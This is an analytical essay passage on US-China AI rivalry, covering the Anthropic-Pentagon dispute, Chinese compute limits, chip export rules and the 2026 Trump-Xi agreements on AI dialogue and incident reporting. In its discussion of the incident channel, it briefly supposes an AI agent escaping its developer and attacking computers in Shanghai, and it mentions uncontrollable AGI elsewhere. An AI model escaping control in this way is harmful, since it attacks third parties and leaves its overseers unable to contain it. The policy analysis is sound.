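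The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Most developers of closed models have that ability, since they can update a model or refuse a customer. Officials who took the argument seriously would eventually want models that only the government could change. Building those would require something closer to a national project than anything the US government has tried.

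Hegseth's choice of punishment suggests that he was not trying to bring the leading developers together, since it drove one of them out of defence work. The episode shows that the government can punish a company severely without owning any of it, but that the punishment has limited effect when the company has many other customers. Anthropic kept building and selling its models, and it signed Trump's accord within about nine days of losing in the appeals court.

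The episode also counts against the hope that a government would be more careful than the companies, because the company asked for limits on how the state could use AI and the state refused them. Those limits concerned weapons and surveillance rather than loss of control, and a government might well take more care over a danger to itself. Still, the way officials responded the first time a company refused them is relevant to people who support a national project because they distrust companies.

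### What China says it wants

China's official plans aim for leadership in AI and its use throughout the economy. In 2017 the government set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything by 2030 would probably not measure its success by how many factories and clinics used AI agents. Rendall and colleagues may be right that Beijing is not yet set on a race to superintelligence, and the plans fit that view.

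Chinese companies have been more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that AGI is his company's goal. These statements are good evidence that some Chinese developers want to build superintelligence, though Wu, like his American counterparts, also has a financial incentive to impress investors. They provide little evidence of what the Chinese leadership wants.

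Chinese companies are less independent of the state than American ones, however. A state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received a board seat, whereas Washington bought almost 10% of Intel and received none. Chinese companies also have much less chance of beating their government in court than Anthropic had in California. If China's leaders decided to merge the country's AI developers, they could probably do so faster than Washington could, and foreign governments might take longer to find out.

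China's diplomacy seems aimed at winning customers and influence. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the organization as a pitch to developing countries to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, has warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

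*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, rejects the idea of a race altogether. The article is weak evidence of restraint, because a country with fewer computers has an obvious interest in persuading its rival to stop racing. Asia Times (2026) reports that several Chinese commentators took a more competitive view, saying that Washington wanted talks about AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

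### What China can build

The evidence on computing power is much clearer. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. All else being equal, a training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about fourteen.

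China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of energy. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though he was defending American export controls at the time. In December, however, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one DeepSeek model. This shows less independence from Nvidia than it may seem to, because answering customers' questions is an easier job for a group of chips than training a new model.

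A shortage of this size makes it hard for China to win a race to superintelligence by building bigger models, but Chinese developers can still follow closely by copying methods and renting computers abroad. A government that is far behind may prefer an agreement to a contest it expects to lose, as *AI 2040* assumes, or it may pool everything it has in a single project, as *AI 2027* imagined. So far the Chinese leadership has announced no such project, and China's AI developers remain separate companies.

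### Who started talking about a race

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that American actors largely created the story of a race to superintelligence. In a 2026 paper, he and three co-authors examined technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry between the US and China.

The public record gives his argument considerable support. In 2024 an American commission recommended racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but nothing comparable from Xi Jinping. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan did set a target for 2030, but the target was to lead in AI, and the plan came out five years before ChatGPT.

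Wu's speech and Alibaba's spending are the best evidence on the other side. But they came after American companies had been announcing the same goal for years, so they could be a response to the American story as easily as a refutation of it. Outsiders can also see less of what happens in China, because American officials and executives argue in public while the Chinese leadership makes its important decisions in private. Compton was wrong to assume in 1942 that Germany was racing, and thirty years later Western governments were wrong about how much germ-weapons work the Soviet Union was hiding.

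Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of where talk of a race came from than as a forecast of what China will do. The origin still matters for policy, because an American national project intended to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

### The race as a reason not to regulate

In American politics, people have used the race mostly to argue for less government involvement in AI, which is nearly the reverse of a national project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead of its rivals. Its clearest example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. In a speech at a Paris summit that February,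 Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to strengthen their armed forces.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that AI raises real questions of national security. But he finds that the security case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that the lead a country gains by going faster will last, that regulation slows developers down considerably, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance, after counting the weapons and accidents that oversight would have prevented.

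He disputes the claim about a lasting lead by pointing out that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead of a few months does not justify permanent damage to safety. The figure somewhat overstates how much the gap has narrowed, because two systems that both approach full marks on a test will score almost the same even if one is much more capable, and companies now keep their strongest models to themselves. A few months might also matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development.

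On the cost of regulation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. The comparison suits some AI rules better than others. Drivers wanted electric cars once they were good enough, so companies could sell what the standards required. But a developer's three-month check that its model would not escape does not attract buyers.

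He is most persuasive on security. Without rules, criminals get better tools for hacking and propaganda in the near term. Within a few years, small groups could get help with biological weapons that only state laboratories could once make. Eventually each country deploys AGI that it cannot control, for fear that the other will do so first. The last is the familiar danger of a race, but the first two do not depend on superintelligence, so even readers who consider it science fiction have reason to worry about them.

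The same slogan about beating China can thus be used to argue for a government takeover or for less government involvement. Since 2025, federal policy has mostly been to step back from the companies, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a prominent exception. On this evidence, a politician who talks about the race is no more likely to want a national project than one who doesn't.

### Selling chips to a rival

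During the Second World War, Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium so that no other country could have it. The Trump administration, by contrast, lets Chinese companies with a licence buy the H200, an AI chip that Bessent describes as Nvidia's second-tier, though it still bans sales of the most advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government would not allow these sales if it were convinced that a lead of a few months in superintelligence would decide the century.

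Selling China good but not excellent chips makes more sense as part of a long commercial contest. The sales earn money for Nvidia and keep Chinese developers used to American technology, which takes customers from Huawei. This strategy assumes there will be many years to enjoy the benefits.

China's behaviour doesn't fit a sprint either. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. If China's leaders expected the race to end in 2028, they would buy every chip they could get, but if they expected it to last for decades, they might accept slower models now in return for independence later. Xi wants access to American chips, and Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, so the lack of orders may also mean that he is holding out for better chips.

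The controls have since tightened. A company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country, and Chinese developers have done this in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power in the region, is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements, effective immediately. Foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must now identify who is using their chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Exporters also need additional licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

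The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Commerce Department only issued it. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed over chip restrictions. American policy on the most important input to AI has changed direction more than once under a single president, partly because of arguments within his cabinet. This hardly looks like a plan to win a race, and a national project would need much steadier decisions from the same officials.

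### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, judged the results on science and technology almost unfruitful. The two leaders did agree to start talks between their governments. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump's current administration.

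Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two commitments on AI from the September summit in Washington: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the same two commitments, but as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

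Whether the channel is worth having depends on its details. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and started attacking computers in Shanghai, a quick call could persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident, which would help crisis stability. But the call would also reveal that an American developer had a model it could not contain, and a government in a race might prefer to say nothing. If the two governments had agreed on a list of incidents to report, staying silent would at least breach the agreement.

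The two governments dispute even the vocabulary. The White House announced in September that both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence". But after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's Chinese-language account described Trump as speaking of cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi as speaking of the risks of "artificial intelligence".

According to the same account, Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", which Thorbecke (2026) discusses in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement, that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

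| Commitment | Date | Form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | September | Both governments' written lists | Agenda and powers |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Both governments' written lists | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | September | China's written list, as something to conclude "as soon as possible" | The memorandum itself |
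| Keeping AI under human control | November | China's written account, as a statement by Xi | What either side would do |
| "Joint guardrails" | November | Trump's spoken remark | Everything |
| People involved in military decisions | November | Bessent's spoken account | Which decisions, and whether China agrees with his account |

China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI, and Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In a single interview, Bessent said both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is narrower and might allow a drone to choose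 and attack a single truck by itself, which the first would rule out.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The agreement was narrow, but a later government could hold the other side to its wording. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because the Soviet Union once built a "dead hand" system to launch its missiles if its leaders were killed.

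Trump's public position makes the private talks harder to interpret. In September he told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. By then, his Treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel. Trump rejected global regulation again on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

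None of the agreed texts limits what either country may build. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think that neither government is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss, and the autumn's results support this view. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between that and the military agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
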